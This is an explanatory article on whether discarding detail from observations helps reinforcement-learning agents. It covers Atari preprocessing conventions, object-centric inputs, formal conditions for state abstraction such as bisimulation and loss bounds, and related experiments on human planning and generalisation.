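# Does discarding detail from observations help reinforcement-learning agents learn faster and generalise?

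## What does it mean to abstract an agent's input?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each time step, the agent receives an observation from its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward. In a video game, the observation is usually an image of the screen, the actions are joystick movements, and the reward is the change in score. The agent learns by adjusting its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward.

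Much of the detail in a game image, such as the background colour, is irrelevant to what the agent should do next. Designers can therefore give the agent a simplified description instead: a coarser image, an image with everything but the objects blanked out, or a plain list of objects and their positions. They hope the agent will need less practice and cope better when the game changes, but the simplification may remove something the policy needs. Most research on the question uses games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, so the conventions of Atari research matter a great deal here.

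### The learning problem

An agent that grabbed the nearest reward every time would play badly, so the quantity to maximise is the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from it under its policy. Many methods estimate a value for each available action and pick the action with the highest value.

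The theory usually assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, a set of states and actions in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. A single game screen lacks this Markov property because, for example, a still image of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes many of the console's states as "perceptually aliased", meaning that different situations produce the same picture. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023) gives the general form, a partially observable process, in which a hidden state generates the observation and several states can generate the same one. In such environments, the agent's input is already missing some information before a designer removes any.

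The experiments often use a convolutional network as the agent's encoder and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the training method. The encoder slides small filters across an image, detecting the same patterns at every position, and outputs a set of internal features. PPO makes actions more likely when they turned out better than expected and less likely when they turned out worse. It limits the size of each update so that one batch of experience cannot change the policy drastically.

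### Structure and detail

An input abstraction is a function φ that maps many different observations to the same simplified one before the policy receives it. If φ(o₁) = φ(o₂), the policy has to treat o₁ and o₂ identically. When two screens differ only in background colour, merging them helps because whatever the agent learns on one immediately applies to the other. But if they differ in the colour of a ghost, and that colour shows whether the ghost is dangerous, the designer who merges them introduces state aliasing, which forces the agent to respond the same way to situations that need different responses.

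Discarding detail in this way often goes together with a second change, adding structure, and the two are easy to confuse. Adding structure means telling the agent how the scene divides into meaningful parts. Mohan and colleagues define it as the use of side information about how a problem decomposes, that is, knowledge absent from the bare decision process. An object detector supplies this kind of knowledge. A designer can add structure without discarding anything, or discard detail without adding any structure:

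| | Detail kept | Detail discarded |
|---|---|---|
| **No structure added** | The image as the game renders it | A shrunken grey image |
| **Structure added** | The rendered image plus object channels | An object mask or an object list |

Object channels are extra image layers, each marking where the objects of one type are. They add to the rendered image without removing anything from it. An object mask blanks out everything outside the detected objects. An object list replaces the image entirely. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026), each entry in the list holds an object's position, its velocity (the change in position since the previous step), and a code for its type.

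The bottom right-hand cell includes intermediate forms. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, test three kinds of mask, which keep each object's appearance, replace every object with a white box, or give each class of object its own shade. They also test "planes", which are object channels without the underlying picture.

An object list is often read from the game's internal state, so strictly speaking it is not a function of the image. Derstroff and colleagues read the objects' positions from the console's memory. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors and takes its object lists directly from the game's internal state. An agent with such a list doesn't have to find the objects itself, so it gains a lot of structure even if the list leaves out other detail.

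Comparing the two inputs in the top row of the table would test discarding alone, and comparing the two on the left would test structure alone. Much of the evidence that people cite for discarding detail instead compares a shrunken grey image with masks, planes or lists, which tests added structure mixed with some further discarding. For example, Blüml and colleagues make their object mask by using an object extractor to blank the background of an image that is already small. If an agent does better with this input, it might be because the background is gone or, equally, because the extractor has pointed out the objects.

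The same confusion arises with the first Atari agents. Mnih and colleagues observed that earlier systems gave each of the console's 128 colours its own channel. Since many games draw each type of object in its own colour, this nearly gave the agent a separate map for each object type. Their own network did not have these separate colour channels, and it averaged 168 points in Breakout, where the better of two earlier systems scored 6. But it was also a deep network rather than a linear learner, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of the input alone.

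### Where the 84×84 image came from

An Atari screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with a palette of 128 colours. The console's working memory holds only 128 bytes, according to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper that introduced the standard software for training agents on these games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that those bytes and the joystick input are enough to infer what happens next. The 33,600 pixels therefore depict a situation that a very short string of numbers could describe, and researchers understandably began to trim the picture early on.

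The usual preprocessing has five steps.

1. The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats that action in between.
2. The software takes the brighter value of each pixel over the last two frames. The console drew some objects only on alternate frames, and without this step they could vanish.
3. It converts colour to grey, typically as 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. Objects of different colour but equal brightness become indistinguishable.
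4. It shrinks the image to 84×84 pixels.
5. It stacks the last four such images, which together span 16 frames of play, as *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) spells out.

The last step adds information, because a stack of images shows which way things are moving. The other steps remove information, so each image that reaches the network has no colour and 7,056 pixels, about a fifth of the original number.

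The 84×84 size goes back to Mnih and colleagues. They found full frames computationally demanding, so they converted them to grey and reduced them to 110×84, which preserves the screen's proportions. They then cropped each frame to an 84×84 region that roughly covered the playing area. The only reason they give for cropping is that their graphics-processor code for convolutions, which Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues had written for image classification, required square inputs.

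That constraint did not last. *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) dropped the square, trimming two rows and halving the frame to 104×80, but otherwise kept the standard settings. The convention survived anyway in Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments, whose Atari code still defaults to 84×84 grey images and a skip of four frames. Gymnasium squeezes the whole screen into the square (height by a factor of 2.5, width by 1.9), whereas the original cropped it. Papers from late 2026 such as *JAXtari* and *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follow the same recipe. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* that sharper images can help, call these choices unexamined standards that arose from the hardware of 2013. They find the same habit in other test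 suites. Agents in DMControl, a set of simulated control tasks, usually receive 84×84 colour images, and those in Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, receive 64×64.

Discarding detail can hide whole objects. In Space Invaders, Mnih and colleagues noticed that a skip of four frames made the lasers invisible because they blinked in time with the skipping, so the team used a skip of three for that game. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar problem in Venture, where the player is a small bright dot that ordinary shrinking can smooth away. The fix was to take the brightest pixel in each 2×2 block before resizing.

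The usual "pixel" baseline is therefore itself an abstraction. Mnih and colleagues call their input "raw pixels", and the phrase is still used, but later experiments that compare object inputs with pixel inputs nearly always use this small grey image rather than the screen as the game renders it.

### Three meanings of "better"

Sample efficiency is how much experience an agent needs to reach a given score. A common test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. Papers report experience in steps or frames, and with a skip of four frames, 10 million steps are 40 million frames.

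Computing time is separate from the number of steps an agent needs to learn. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five networks together and raised the aggregate score on Atari 100k from 0.84 to 0.96 with the same number of steps but about eight times the computation. Simplified inputs can also change computing time without changing the number of steps. On one graphics processor, the PPO agents of Delfosse and colleagues complete 100 million steps in under an hour from images and in under 17 minutes from object lists, largely because the software no longer has to draw anything. This is a gain in throughput, the number of steps per second, and doesn't depend on whether the agent learns. Some simplified inputs take longer to train on than others. For equal amounts of play, Blüml and colleagues report an average of 1 hour 38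 minutes per training run with an object list and two to four hours with the grey image or a single-layer mask. Planes took six to ten hours because every object type adds a layer.

The third meaning is performance in situations the agent has not encountered. Researchers measure it with a zero-shot test, in which they train the agent in one set of environments and score it in another without further training. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) formally defines the two sets as non-overlapping but drawn from the same distribution. Tests on Procgen fit this definition. Trumpp and colleagues, for example, train on 200 or 500 levels and test on new ones from the same generator. The Atari tests are harder because the agent trains only on the original game and is then tested on a version with altered colours or rules.

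Raw scores differ wildly between games, so researchers rescale them. The human-normalised score is

(agent − random play) / (human − random play),

which puts random play at 0 and the reference human at 1. Who that human is varies. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* uses a professional games tester, while other papers speak of an average player. Applied to the averages that Mnih and colleagues published in 2013, the formula gives their agent 5.6 in Breakout and 0.06 in Seaquest. Across their seven games the mean is 1.43, apparently well above human level, yet the agent was at 0.53 or below in four of them. Breakout alone supplies more than half the total. The median is 0.53, and it would stay at 0.53 if the three worst scores dropped to zero.

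For these reasons Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores of all training runs on all games, drops the top and bottom quarters, and averages the rest. They also ask for confidence intervals, because chance strongly affects any single run. On Atari 100k they found that a median would need 50 to 100 runs to be reliable, far more than most groups can run. The interquartile mean needs fewer, but with only three runs the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. Blüml and colleagues and Delfosse and colleagues both use three runs, so small differences in their results are weak evidence.

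Zero-shot tests add another complication, because a drop in score can be expressed in more than one way. The PPO agent that Blüml and colleagues trained on grey images wins Pong by the maximum of 21 points. When the opponent stands still until the agent has hit the ball, the agent's score falls to −4.38. Blüml and colleagues divide the new score by the old, which gives −0.21. Derstroff and colleagues first subtract the lowest possible score, −21, from both, and by their formula the same agent retains 40% of its performance.

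## Why would seeing less help an agent recognise similar situations?

An agent in an unfamiliar situation can only draw on what it learned in similar ones. In *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shanahan and Mitchell (2022) use "abstraction" to mean seeing such a similarity, forming a concept from it and applying the concept to a new case. Their example is Josie, a five-year-old who goes to nursery by car and to the shops on foot. From these trips she forms the concept of a journey, which has a starting point, a path, obstacles and a destination. The concept leaves out the colour of the car. When she later has to fetch a ring from a distant castle in a computer game, she knows to look for a means of transport.

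An input abstraction seems to give an agent a simple way to recognise similar situations. It groups together all the situations that share a simplified input, and each group works like a concept because the agent has to treat every member alike. When a new situation falls into an existing group, the agent already has a response to it.

### Counting cases on a grid

Suppose a player has to reach a target on an empty 10×10 grid. The player can be on any of 100 squares and the target on any of the other 99, so an agent that receives both positions and learns about each pair separately has to learn 9,900 cases.

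But the agent needs only the offset to choose a move, meaning how many columns and rows away the target is. Each number runs from −9 to 9, which gives 19 × 19 = 361 combinations, or 360 without the one where player and target coincide. An agent that receives offsets therefore has 27.5 times fewer cases to learn. The ratio is n(n + 1)/4 on an n×n grid, so it would be 105 on a 20×20 grid.

Offsets also let the agent act in places where it hasn't trained. An agent that has practised only in the top five rows has seen every offset of up to four rows, so it can handle those offsets in the bottom half without further training.

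The figure of 27.5 is an average. The offset "one column to the right" covers 90 pairs of positions, while "nine columns right and nine rows up" covers only one. The figure also assumes that the agent learns each case in isolation. A neural network already applies some of what it learns from one input to similar ones, so the benefit could be much smaller.

Ye, Khalifa and colleagues applied the same idea to images in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020). They redrew the screens of simple two-dimensional games so that the player was always in the centre and facing up, and cropped the view to the player's surroundings. Agents trained on these views did better on levels they had not seen before.

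In one of their games, a small leftover detail spoiled the effect. The key and the door were always to the player's left in training and always to the right in the test. Agents learned to go left, even with the rotated and cropped view. Ye and colleagues concluded that the agents were inferring the original orientation from the picture of the player, which had rotated with the rest of the screen. The picture had become a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but has no necessary link to the task. When Ye and colleagues replaced it with a plain square, performance improved in every experiment. This is fairly direct evidence for discarding detail, since the square added no information.

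### When walls make position matter

If the grid has a wall, the same offset can require different moves. When the target is two squares to the player's right, the player should step right if nothing is in between, but walk around if the wall is in the way. An agent that receives only offsets cannot learn both responses. Receiving full positions would let it learn both, even if its input doesn't show the wall, because the wall never moves and the agent can learn that stepping right from that particular square fails.

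In *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a similar kind of merging. Their agents received the coordinates of the player and the goal, but not those of the fixed obstacles. One agent treated two situations as equivalent if a quarter-turn of the grid changed one into the other. Without obstacles, it matched the best method in the comparison. As the number of obstacles increased, its performance fell much faster than an ordinary agent's.

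Errors near a wall also spread. The agent estimates a square's value partly from the values of the squares it can reach next, so a mistake beside the wall affects the estimates for neighbouring squares and then for their neighbours. Chang and colleagues prove that if merging distorts a single step of this calculation by at most δ, the values can be wrong by up to δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the worst-case error is 100 times δ. The next section sets out the formal conditions under which merging is safe.

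### Treating walls as objects

Another way to deal with walls is to describe them to the agent. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) does this for Taxi, a standard test problem in which a taxi on a grid must take a passenger to a destination. The representation has four classes of object (taxi, passenger, destination and wall) and relations between objects, such as whether the taxi is touching a wall to its north. Rules apply to whole classes, so once the agent has learned that driving north into a wall has no effect, it can apply this to every wall on the grid.

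The agent describes each situation with seven yes-or-no terms. The first four record whether there is a wall to the north, south, east or west, and the others record whether the taxi is at the passenger, whether it is at the destination, and whether the passenger is inside. If driving east moves the taxi one square in both situation 1001001 and situation 1000001, the algorithm combines them into 100\*001, where the asterisk means that a wall to the west makes no difference to driving east.

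Diuk and colleagues compared this learner with Factored-Rmax, which explores in the same way but describes the taxi by its coordinates. They measured the average number of steps, over 100 runs, that each learner needed before it could act optimally from six test positions.

| | 5×5 grid | 10×10 grid | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible states | 500 | 7,200 | 14.4 times |
| Steps, object-oriented learner | 529 | 821 | 1.55 times |
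| Steps, Factored-Rmax | 1,676 | 19,866 | 11.85 times |

On the larger grid, the object-oriented learner needed about 1/24 as much experience as Factored-Rmax. Factored-Rmax had to learn the effect of each wall separately, as a fact about one location, so it needed more experience when the grid had more squares and walls.

However, the object-oriented learner received more information than Factored-Rmax. Both received the taxi's coordinates, but the object-oriented learner also received the positions of the walls and the relations between objects. Factored-Rmax was told only whether the passenger was in the taxi and whether the taxi was at the destination. The Taxi result is therefore strong evidence for adding structure, but little evidence about discarding detail. The object-oriented learner worked out for itself which terms to ignore, using a vocabulary that the designers had chosen well.

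The method also learned an optimal route through the first screen of the Atari game Pitfall after 494 actions. A simple program found the objects by their colours. Both tasks are deterministic, so an action in a given situation always has the same result. The first author's dissertation, *An object-oriented representation for efficient reinforcement learning* (Diuk Wasser), adds algorithms for environments that involve chance. Marom and Rosman (2018) found in *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning* that the original framework could learn only some classes of task efficiently. Their version covers more classes and carries learned rules of movement over to new Taxi and Sokoban tasks without further training.

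### Do deep agents lack concepts?

Shanahan and Mitchell argue that deep reinforcement learning needs so much experience, and transfers so poorly, because its agents cannot form abstractions that are general enough. They cite a study in which Voudouris and colleagues compared children aged six to ten with the agents entered in the 2019 Animal-AI competition. The competition's tasks imitated experiments on animal cognition, and developers did not know them in advance. In one task, food sat on a pillar too high to reach, and the solution was to push a box into the pillar. Forty-two percent of the children solved it, but none of the agents did.

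The children had never seen an object on a pillar in the video or practice levels that introduced the game. But they had spent years in a world where one object can knock down another, whereas the agents had experienced only a sparse virtual arena. Shanahan and Mitchell acknowledge this difference. The agents may have failed because they lacked experience, not because they lacked the capacity for abstraction, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

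*Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan, 2016) gives an earlier, more controlled test. It proposes an agent with a neural network that turns images into symbols and a second part that learns to act from those symbols. In the test game, the player gains a point for each cross collected and loses one for each circle. The network first learns to pick out shapes from 5,000 random images. The agent then records where each nearby object is relative to the player and learns separate action values for each pair of object types. It therefore treats a cross two squares to the player's left as the same case anywhere on the screen.

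Garnelo and colleagues compared this agent with a deep Q-network (DQN), the kind of agent Mnih and colleagues built to play Atari games. They measured the percentage of collected objects that were crosses, which would be about 50% for an agent choosing at random.

| Training layout | Test layout | Symbolic agent | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | about 70% | 100% |
| Random | Random | about 70% | about 50% |
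| Fixed | Random | about 70% | about 50% |

On the fixed layout, DQN quickly found that moving diagonally hit only crosses, a strategy that was perfect there but useless in any other layout. The symbolic agent learned a more general strategy but never played the fixed layout as well, partly because it ignored everything beyond a certain distance and could get stuck in a spot surrounded by circles. Garnelo and colleagues accepted this weaker play in exchange for much faster training.

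DQN trained for only 100,000 steps, and Garnelo and colleagues acknowledge that it might eventually have learned the random game. The symbolic agent also differed from DQN in using object types, relative positions, a limited field of view and a different learning method, and the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the difference in performance.

### How people simplify a maze

People seem to discard detail when they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked participants to move a dot through a series of mazes, each with seven obstacles in a new arrangement. They predicted that people would consider only some of the obstacles and plan as though the rest did not exist. In their model, the value of considering a set of obstacles c is

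V(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

π_c is the plan that looks best when only the obstacles in c count, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in c. The agent loses one point for each step in the maze, so an obstacle is worth considering only if doing so saves more than about one step.

In the first experiment, 161 participants rated how aware they were of each obstacle. The model sorted the 84 obstacles into those people should consider and those they should ignore, and this agreed fairly well with the ratings (an association of 0.52, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect). Memory tests gave similar results, as did a version in which participants had to uncover obstacles with the mouse. Ho and colleagues also ran control groups who looked at the same patterns without planning, or followed a trail along someone else's route. Even after the analysis accounted for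 these groups, the model still helped predict what the planners remembered.

However, people don't simplify optimally. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data, ran a new experiment, and found that attention spills over, so people tend to notice irrelevant obstacles near relevant ones. This did little harm, as participants solved 95% of the mazes within 20 seconds. They were even faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the model, perhaps because the model leaves out other features that make a maze easy, such as having all the relevant obstacles on one side.

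These studies support a different kind of simplification from an input abstraction. In most of the experiments, participants saw the whole maze before they moved, and they decided what to ignore in each new maze. An obstacle could be irrelevant in one maze while a similar one blocked the best route in the next. By contrast, a designer who simplifies an agent's input decides what to leave out once, before training, and the agent cannot recover the missing detail. The participants also knew the rules from the start, so the experiments concern planning rather than learning by trial and error. Ho and colleagues leave open how people learn what to ignore.

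### Supplied groupings and learned ones

The designer of an agent that receives offsets already knew that position is irrelevant on an empty grid and built this into the input. The agent benefits from the grouping without having discovered it, but it cannot revise the grouping when someone adds a wall, and it has not learned to find a suitable grouping for another task.

Shanahan and Mitchell want agents that form concepts for themselves. They are wary of systems in which a separate stage divides the world into objects before any reasoning starts, because the best way to describe a situation depends on which past situations the agent is comparing it with. Their diagnosis of deep agents is a weaker argument for object lists than it first appears. If agents fail because they cannot form abstractions, giving them a ready-made one helps with one task but does not teach them to form their own.

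A network can also group similar situations internally, without a simplified input. Its encoder may produce nearly the same features for two screens that differ only in their background, and the policy will then respond to both alike. A later section covers methods that encourage this. But the network has to find the right grouping from experience, and its training may not require one. For example, DQN could score 100% on the fixed layout without learning what a cross was.

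Chang and colleagues tried a compromise in which the designer proposes a grouping and the agent learns where to use it. They trained two networks to predict the result of each action, only one of which had to treat rotated situations as equivalent. Where the two predictions differed unusually strongly, the agent learned about the situation separately instead of grouping it with its rotated versions. On the grid, this agent performed well however many obstacles there were. The extra networks add computing time, and the agent gains little over ordinary learning when something like gravity breaks the symmetry almost everywhere.

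## How much can be discarded before the policy suffers?

An agent that receives only offsets chooses badly near a wall because it merges situations that need different moves. Merging two situations only if the same action is best in both keeps the best policy available, but many agents would still fail to find it. They choose actions by estimating values, and those estimates can depend on detail that the best policy ignores.

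*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) distinguishes five conditions for merging states, from strict to lenient. The theory concerns the states of a Markov decision process, so it assumes that the full input contains everything that affects what happens next.

### Five conditions for merging

The conditions refer to action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If that policy is the best one, Q(s, a) is the optimal action value.

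Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each condition guarantees for two ways of finding a policy. Planning computes a policy from a known model of the merged problem. Q-learning works from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards

r + γ × (the highest estimate in the next state),

where r is the reward. DQN applies the same rule with a neural network.

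| Condition | What merged states must share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same model** (bisimulation) | For each action, the reward and the chance of reaching each merged group | Optimal | Optimal |
| **Same values under every policy** | The value of each action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards | Optimal | Optimal |
| **Same optimal action values** | The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Optimal | Optimal |
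| **Same optimal action and value** | The best action and its value | Optimal | Optimal, but the estimates may never settle |
| **Same optimal action** | The best action | Can fail | Can fail |

An abstraction that meets one condition also meets every condition below it, and the lower conditions allow more merging. In the second row, "every policy" has to mean every policy that treats merged states alike, which is the only kind an agent with merged input can follow. Under other policies, two states with the same model could differ in value just because the policy acts well after one and badly after the other. In the fourth row, the estimates settle if the agent chooses its actions by a fixed rule while it learns. Even if they don't settle, the action with the highest estimate is the best one.

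Walsh and colleagues illustrate the lower three conditions with a small grid. A state consists of the agent's column and row, a colour and a counter, and the colour and counter each have d possible values. Besides moving, the agent can take two actions that leave its position unchanged. It can raise the counter, which loses it one point, or change the colour, which loses it more points the higher the colour's number is.

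An abstraction that preserves all the optimal action values can drop only the counter. It has to keep the colour because the penalty for changing the colour depends on the current one. If d is 10, this leaves 10 states per square instead of 100. An abstraction that preserves just the best action and its value can drop the colour too, which leaves one state per square. The most lenient condition also allows the abstraction to drop the row, because the best action happens to depend only on the column, but planning with that abstraction produces a suboptimal policy.

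Some details don't affect the best action, but only the most lenient condition allows an abstraction to drop them. Suppose a game shows a countdown to a bonus that arrives whatever the player does. The value of every state depends on the countdown, so an abstraction that meets any of the other four conditions must keep it.

### Why the right action is not enough

Merging states based only on their best action can fail. Suppose an agent in state s₀ chooses between L and R, with a discount factor of 0.9. L gives no reward and leads to s₁, where the best return is 10. R gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₂, where the best return is 0. Action a is best in both s₁ and s₂, so the most lenient condition allows an abstraction to merge them.

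If s₁ and s₂ have equal weight in the merged state, its value is the average of 10 and 0, which is 5. The agent then values its two options as follows.

| Action in s₀ | True value | Value with s₁ and s₂ merged |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| R | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 |

The agent takes R and earns 1 instead of 9. The best policy, which is L followed by a, was available to it throughout.

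Changing the weights would not help. If s₁ has weight w, the merged state is worth 10w, so L looks worth 9w and R looks worth 1 + 9w. R is ahead by 1 whatever w is, because both actions now seem to lead to the same state and R gives a larger immediate reward. In Q-learning, the weights also depend on the agent's behaviour. An agent that prefers R mostly visits s₂, so the value of the merged state falls towards 0 and the true value of L becomes even harder to find.

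The example shows the difference between whether an agent can express a good policy and whether it can learn that policy. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, measures how much value an agent loses by following the best policy that the merged input can express, which is zero in this example. Abel points out that an agent must be able to express a good policy in order to learn it, but may still fail to learn it.

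The error comes from estimating the values of L and R through the merged state. An agent that tried each action, followed it with action a, and added up all the rewards would get a return of 9 for L and 1 for R. It would choose correctly even though it could not tell s₁ from s₂. Walsh and colleagues therefore note that policy search, which adjusts a policy directly, may still work under the most lenient condition. However, complete returns vary more than one-step estimates because they include the effects of every chance event along the way.

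PPO usually combines the two approaches, using a parameter λ to set the balance between the estimated value of the next state (λ = 0) and complete returns (λ = 1). In this example, PPO's estimate favours L whenever λ is greater than 1/9, and a common setting is 0.95. A high λ gives less protection if the abstraction keeps the two branches merged for many steps, because the weight on their eventual difference shrinks with each step. An abstraction that misleads DQN may therefore do little harm to PPO, so a result for one does not necessarily apply to the other.

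### What bisimulation preserves

Bisimulation is the strictest of the five conditions. It requires that for any merged states s₁ and s₂, every action a and every group x,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(x | s₁, a) = P(x | s₂, a),

where R is the reward and P(x | s, a) is the chance that the next state falls in group x. The two states need not lead to the same next state. They only have to lead to the same group with the same probability.

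Abel gives the example of a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. The agent's sideways position affects neither its reward nor its progress, so merging all the squares in each row is a bisimulation. A hallway five squares wide and 20 long then has 20 states instead of 100.

Merging the squares in just one row is not a bisimulation. When the agent steps forward from the merged row, the square it reaches depends on its sideways position, which the merged state no longer contains. This abstraction discards less detail than merging every row but fails the strictest condition, so restoring detail does not always make an abstraction safer in every respect. Merging one row still preserves the optimal action values, so Q-learning would work.

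Value-based methods start from a wrong guess at the action values and improve it by repeated updates. If the agent cannot tell the states in a group apart, each guess must give them all the same action values. In *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Jiang (2019) prove that an exact update always turns one such guess into another if and only if the abstraction is a bisimulation, the strictest condition. With an abstraction that only preserves the optimal action values, the agent can represent the correct answer but perhaps not all the intermediate guesses.

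Bisimulation also has a practical advantage, because a designer who knows a game's rules can check it without solving the game. Checking whether two states have the same optimal action values requires knowing those values, which are what the agent is trying to learn. Abel proposes that a good abstraction should be easy to find, speed up learning and preserve good policies, and shows that any two of these aims are trivial to achieve together. For instance, merging states by their best action gives a small problem that can still express the optimal policy, but it requires solving the original problem first.

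Walsh and colleagues still do this work, but try to spread it over several tasks. Their algorithm solves a set of related problems, finds the variables that are irrelevant in all of them, and drops those variables from new problems of the same kind. Researchers can also try to train a neural network to learn a bisimulation from full-detail input, as a later section describes.

### Merging states that are nearly alike

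Two situations in a game rarely have exactly the same value, so a strict application of these conditions would allow little merging. Abel, in work with Hershkowitz and Littman, asks how much an agent can lose if the states it merges are only similar. Suppose that within each group the optimal value of any action varies by at most ε, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that follows the best policy for the merged problem then loses at most

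2ε / (1 − γ)².

The proof has three steps.

1. Merging can distort each estimate by up to ε. These errors build up from one estimate to the next, as they do near a wall, to at most ε/(1 − γ).
2. The error may make the best action look worse and another action look better. The action that the agent chooses can therefore be worse than the best one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. The agent can make a mistake of this size at every step, which multiplies the possible loss by another 1/(1 − γ).

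The bound depends heavily on the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Highest possible return | Largest loss with ε = 0.01 | Bound is empty from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | ε = 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | ε = 0.005 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent keeps at least 8 of a possible 10 points. With 0.99, a common choice for Atari games, the bound on the loss is 200, but no policy can earn more than 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most a fifth of the highest possible return at 0.99, ε would have to be 0.001 on a scale that runs to 100. Hardly any useful simplification of a game screen could be that accurate.

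An abstraction can work well even when the bound on its loss is too loose to be informative, because the bound covers the worst case, in which the agent makes the largest possible mistake at every step. In Abel's experiments on small problems, a larger ε always gave fewer states and a greater loss, but the loss for a given reduction in states differed from task to task. The theory identifies what can go wrong, but the actual loss in a particular game has to be measured by experiment.

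Grouping states by similarity can also be ambiguous. State A may be within ε of B, and B within ε of C, while A and C are more than ε apart. A designer then has to decide whether to group B with A or with C. One solution is to divide the range of values into bins of width d and merge states if, for each action, their values fall into the same bin. The loss bound keeps the same form, with d in place of ε.

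These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that near-optimal performance is sometimes guaranteed even if the merged problem lacks the Markov property, and that dropping this requirement allows considerably more merging.

### Starting coarse and adding detail

The bounds so far assume that the agent solves the merged problem perfectly. In practice its experience is limited, and it may lose more from poor estimates than from merging. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, puts both kinds of error into one bound:

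value error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error is how far the agent's estimates would still move in one more update on the merged problem. The abstraction error is based on how much a state's rewards and consequences can differ from those of the states that its group represents.

More practice reduces the learning error but not the abstraction error, which comes from the merging. Once the learning error is the smaller of the two, more practice helps little, so Rosas recommends starting with a coarse abstraction and switching to a finer one at that point. In tests on small problems, agents using this rule performed near-optimally while discarding much of the information about states and actions.

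The right amount of detail thus depends on how much the agent has already learned. A simplification that helps during the first hour of play could limit the agent after a hundred hours, which is a reason to be careful with comparisons based on short training runs. Rosas's method is not easy to apply, however, because the agent needs an estimate of how much states differ before it can decide which ones to merge.

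### The warm–cold game

The theory so far concerns a single task. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study when an abstraction helps an agent in situations it never met in training.

Their main example is a version of the children's game "hot and cold". An agent moves up, down, left or right on an endless grid in search of a goal. It never observes its position, only whether its last move took it closer to the goal ("warm") or further away ("cold"). The agent starts within three steps of the goal in training and much further away in the test, for example 50 steps.

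A single signal is not enough to act on, so the agent needs to remember some past moves and signals. But an agent that treated every complete history as a separate case would never finish learning, because there are infinitely many. Mustakim and Lehnert argue that the agent needs to distinguish only eight directions in which the goal might lie. These directions mean the same thing at any distance, so a policy based on them should also work far from the goal.

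In the experiment, the abstraction keeps the last k moves and signals and discards everything earlier. With four possible moves and two possible signals at each step, there are at most 8ᵏ different inputs, which is 64 for two steps and 4,096 for four. The stack of four frames used in Atari research is the same kind of abstraction, since it also keeps only a short stretch of the past.

In this experiment, Mustakim and Lehnert build the agent's policy from counts rather than by trial and error. For each k-step history that can arise from the training positions, they count how often each move is optimal and store the counts in a dictionary. During the test, the agent looks up its recent history and picks a move at random in proportion to the counts. If the history is missing from the dictionary, the agent picks one of the four moves with equal probability. It makes five attempts from each starting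 position, with a limit of 500 steps per attempt.

Mustakim and Lehnert counted the suboptimal moves from 50 steps away. Histories of four steps worked best, and histories of one or two steps led to many more mistakes. A single step shows whether the last move helped, but nothing about the other axis. Mistakes rose again with more than four steps. Nearly all of the increase came from histories missing from the dictionary, and the agent still made few mistakes after histories it could look up.

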